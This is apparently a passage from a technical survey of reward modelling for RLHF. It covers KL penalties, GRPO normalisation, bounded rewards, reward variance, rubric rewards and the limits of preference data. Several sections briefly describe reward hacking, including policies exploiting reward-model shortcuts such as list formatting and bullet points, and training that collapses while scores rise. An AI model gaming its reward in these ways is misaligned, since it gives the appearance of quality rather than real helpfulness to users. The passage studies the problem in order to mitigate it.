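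The penalty can also preserve a bias in the starting model. If people are evenly split between A and B but the starting model writes A 80% of the time, the reward gap is zero and the trained policy still writes A 80% of the time. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which rewards variety. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, regardless of the starting model. For real text, they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. This restricted method reduced the distance between the policy's answer frequencies and those implied by the reward model by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for the smaller OPT 1.3B.

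The method aims to reduce that distance, so the result shows that the training worked but does not show that people liked the answers more. Matching the votes is also a strange goal for factual questions. If 10% of people prefer a wrong answer, the policy should not write it 10% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising the average score, which the penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This would be awkward with Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give shares of 67%, 33% and 0%, but adding 100 to each score would make the shares almost equal.

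*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the ordinary penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could have written, so in theory the collapse is never total. But a minority's preferred answer would almost never appear if its probability were 1 in 10,000.

### Standardising scores within a group

GRPO takes a group of the policy's answers to each prompt and replaces each score $r_i$ with

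$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores.

| Scores in the group | Standardised scores |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1.41, −0.59, −0.82 |

Standardising rewards within a group keeps the relative spacing of the answers but removes differences in scale between prompts. This helps if those differences are accidents of training. It does harm if they carry information, as when the scores measure willingness to pay and the answers to one prompt differ by \$20 while the answers to another differ by 2 cents. Standardising also enlarges meaningless differences between answers that are nearly the same.

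When GRPO compares answers in groups of two, it discards the size of the reward difference, because the better answer always gets a normalised reward of 1 and the worse one −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy that GRPO converges to, ignoring its cap on large updates. If the starting model writes two answers equally often, their formula for groups of two gives the better answer a probability of 71% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.04$, which was then the default in a popular training library. These probabilities are the same whether the better answer leads by 5 points or 0.005. Under the exponential formula, a lead of 0.005 at $\beta = 0.04$ would give it a probability of only 53%.

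Larger groups keep more information, but GRPO still converges to a different policy from the exponential one, partly because its penalty behaves differently during training. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO produces the exponential policy if the developer stops dividing by the standard deviation and uses the ordinary penalty.

### Diminishing returns

The average score is a linear objective, so every added point of reward counts equally in training. Suppose people prefer answer A to a reference answer 99% of the time and prefer answer B to it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, most readers would hardly care whether they got A or B. But B's score is 2.31 points higher, so training multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by 10 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 10 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model is unlikely to measure such a difference reliably.

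Wang and colleagues propose training on a transformed score:

$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. In the example, the transformed scores of A and B differ by only 0.009, which multiplies the odds by 1.01 at $\beta = 1$ and by 1.09 at $\beta = 0.1$. An extra point of raw score counts almost fully when an answer is far below the reference, half as much when it is level, and hardly at all when it is far above.

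The formula comes from a different goal, which is for the policy to write what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. An answer is "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. By Bayes' rule, the policy's probability for each answer is then proportional to the starting model's probability times the probability that the answer is good. The exponential formula gives the same policy at $\beta = 1$ if the score is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good, which is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ under Bradley-Terry. The diminishing returns therefore follow from the definition of "good", not from measurements of how much people value each improvement.

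The reference score must be subtracted before a nonlinear transformation is applied, because the raw score's zero point is arbitrary and would otherwise affect the result. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers.

The experiments used small reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. Policies trained on transformed scores had higher win rates at every distance from the starting model, as judged by two larger models. They also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, as the exponential formula predicts, and taking the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

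The transformation also changes how two reward models combine. The transformed scores add up to log 0.81 for the answer that wins 90% of the time on both qualities and log 0.45 for the one that wins 45% and 99% of the time, so the balanced answer scores higher. Adding transformed scores gave better results in best-of-n sampling too, where transforming a single reward model's scores could not change which answer was chosen.

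### Bounded rewards

The transformed score has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Training then maximises the predicted chance of beating the reference answer. They compared this reward with other methods by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. These are length-controlled win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data:

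| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score divided by its standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid transformation | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid transformation prevented a complete breakdown, but the policy ended up slightly worse than it started. The sigmoid did best, though diminishing returns may explain little of its advantage, because rescaling scores linearly to run from 0 to 1 came within 4 points of it. Both the sigmoid and the rescaling shrink the gaps between scores relative to the penalty, which was very light here ($\beta = 0.005$). In a related test, a heavier penalty on raw scores also raised the win rate.

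Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the sigmoid's effect on the critic, a second network in PPO that learns to predict rewards and has trouble with very large ones. The sigmoid helped less in GRPO, which has no critic. It also did little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

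### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

The exponential formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Developers usually stop much earlier, so the result also depends on how fast training moves. Razin and colleagues show that this speed depends on the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in score between two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same score, changing the policy barely changes the average score, so training is slow.

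"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards across the model's answers to the power $-1/3$. If every gap between rewards shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the lower bound on the time rises by a factor of 4.6. Training can be slow even with an accurate reward model, because it can order all answers correctly while giving the likely ones almost equal scores. In a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower by any factor than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong but scores one good answer far above the rest.

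In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate model with small gaps between scores, by compressing the true scores without changing their order. All the models had the same overall scale. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures.

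| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True order, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward itself was slower than training on one of its proxies. Across the six reward models (excluding the true reward), the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward, which was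 designed to be accurate and slow.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imitations, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance and its scores rose the most, but it did not produce the best policies. No single reward model was best for every policy, because variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write.

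These experiments used RLOO, which normally compares the scores in a group without dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel the effect of shrinking all the gaps between scores by the same factor, but would not help a reward model whose small gaps are mostly noise.

### When a good answer delays a better one

Giving a mediocre answer its correct score can also slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a simple policy in which training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. Each answer's weight grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

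Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% and bad ones 79%, with scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.62, so the excellent answer scores 1.62 above average and the mediocre one 1.42 above. The excellent answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, which is more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model had wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, only the excellent answer would have been above average, and the policy would have moved straight to it.

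Partial credit can cause the same delay. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the policy with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the policy with the stricter reward learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases only partial credit succeeded, so a finer reward is not reliably better or worse.

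The theory led to a modified accuracy test for reward models. The new measure does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training will make such answers less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

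### Errors among the best answers

The exponential formula also means that mistakes about excellent answers cost more than mistakes about poor ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, measure an answer's true quality by the share of the starting model's answers that it beats, so quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They assume that the reward model's score depends only on this quality and has the same even spread, though it may put answers in the wrong order. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then

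$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy takes 63% of its answers from the top-scoring tenth and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. A reward model with no errors gives a win rate of 90.0%. If it reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, the win rate is 89.8%, but if it reverses the better half, it is 59.5%.

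Reversing the order of the better half of answers also makes training harmful past a certain point. The win rate rises from 56% at $\beta = 1$ to 63% at 0.2, then falls to 60% at 0.1 and 55% at 0.05. The policy first learns to avoid bad answers, then to prefer good answers to excellent ones. Real reward models can violate the theorem's assumptions by giving very different scores to two equally good answers.

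Examples of excellent answers are hard to collect, since the policy rarely writes them. Answers from stronger models are easy to get, but a Bradley-Terry model may learn their style instead of their quality. Zhang and colleagues use these stronger answers to write rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric, compares the two highest-scoring answers, adds criteria that separate them, and repeats the process with the new rubric. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. A cheaper model checks each answer against the criteria, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

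They trained Qwen3 8B Base with these scores. The table shows its win rates against Qwen3 8B, a stronger version of the same model, and how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong and weak answers:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, finance | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
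| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing great answers instead of good ones improved agreement on strong pairs and produced better policies, as the theory predicts. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% does not mean the rubric did worse than guessing. Adding criteria gives the rubric more possible scores, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties. The last row fits the theory less well, since the policy improved while agreement on strong pairs fell slightly.

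GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which favours the method. But scores also rose on two professional benchmarks with expert-written criteria, from 0.300 to 0.351 in medicine and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. Policies trained on the refined rubrics improved for longer before their quality declined.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative judges with almost the same accuracy. They scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train a Qwen3 8B policy. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

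On HelpSteer3, the judge behind the successful policy gave the wrong reason for 40% of its correct choices, and the other judge did so for 59%. Gemini 3 Pro assessed the reasons by comparing each judge's written explanation with a reference explanation. For example, if a user's presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but do so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts can then learn to add bullet points.

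Two judges can differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues also trained judges to match the reference explanations, and these judges produced better policies than judges trained only to pick the right answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can rely on the same shortcuts, but it produces no explanation to check.

### What perfect rankings leave out

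Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinal labels can't always identify the best model when a model has to trade one prompt off against another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that the resulting loss can be large, even when the developer can request unlimited, noiseless labels during training.

They treat a language model as a fixed set of $m$ strategies, learned before this stage, and a rule that chooses a strategy for each prompt. Training can change only the rule, and there are far more prompts than the model can tell apart. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, the model can't distinguish three prompts and must use the same strategy for all of them:

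| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

C is the best choice, although it doesn't come first on any prompt. If C's value were 0.1 on every prompt, all three rankings would stay the same, but its total would be 0.3 and A would be best. No method that uses only the rankings can identify the best choice in both cases. A Bradley-Terry fit would rank A first in both, because A has the highest Borda count.

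The general theorem shows that, for any starting model and training method, there is some set of values for which the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. This is a worst case, so we can't infer from it how much developers usually lose. The problem in the example also disappears if the model can tell the prompts apart well enough to use A on the first two and B on the third.

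Noise in the labels could reveal the missing values under the logistic formula. But it need not help if the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its value, as in the formula that Choi and colleagues used for robots, because multiplying every value on one prompt by 10 would leave the probability of each choice unchanged. With this kind of noise, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to $m$.

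Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is a strategy like C. It wastes time on easy problems but prevents mistakes on hard ones, and the model can't reliably predict which problems need it. For each of 50 questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human annotator, compare two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Because both answers were always correct, the test captured the drawback of backtracking but not its main benefit, which is turning wrong answers into right ones.

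Annotators could call a tie unless one answer is much better, but this works only where a rough notion of success is enough. Adding a few ratings to the comparisons is more promising. A result from voting theory shows that ratings can keep the loss within a constant factor, and the number needed grows only with the square of $\log m$. Annotators could supply these ratings by flagging especially poor answers or stating how much better one answer is than another.
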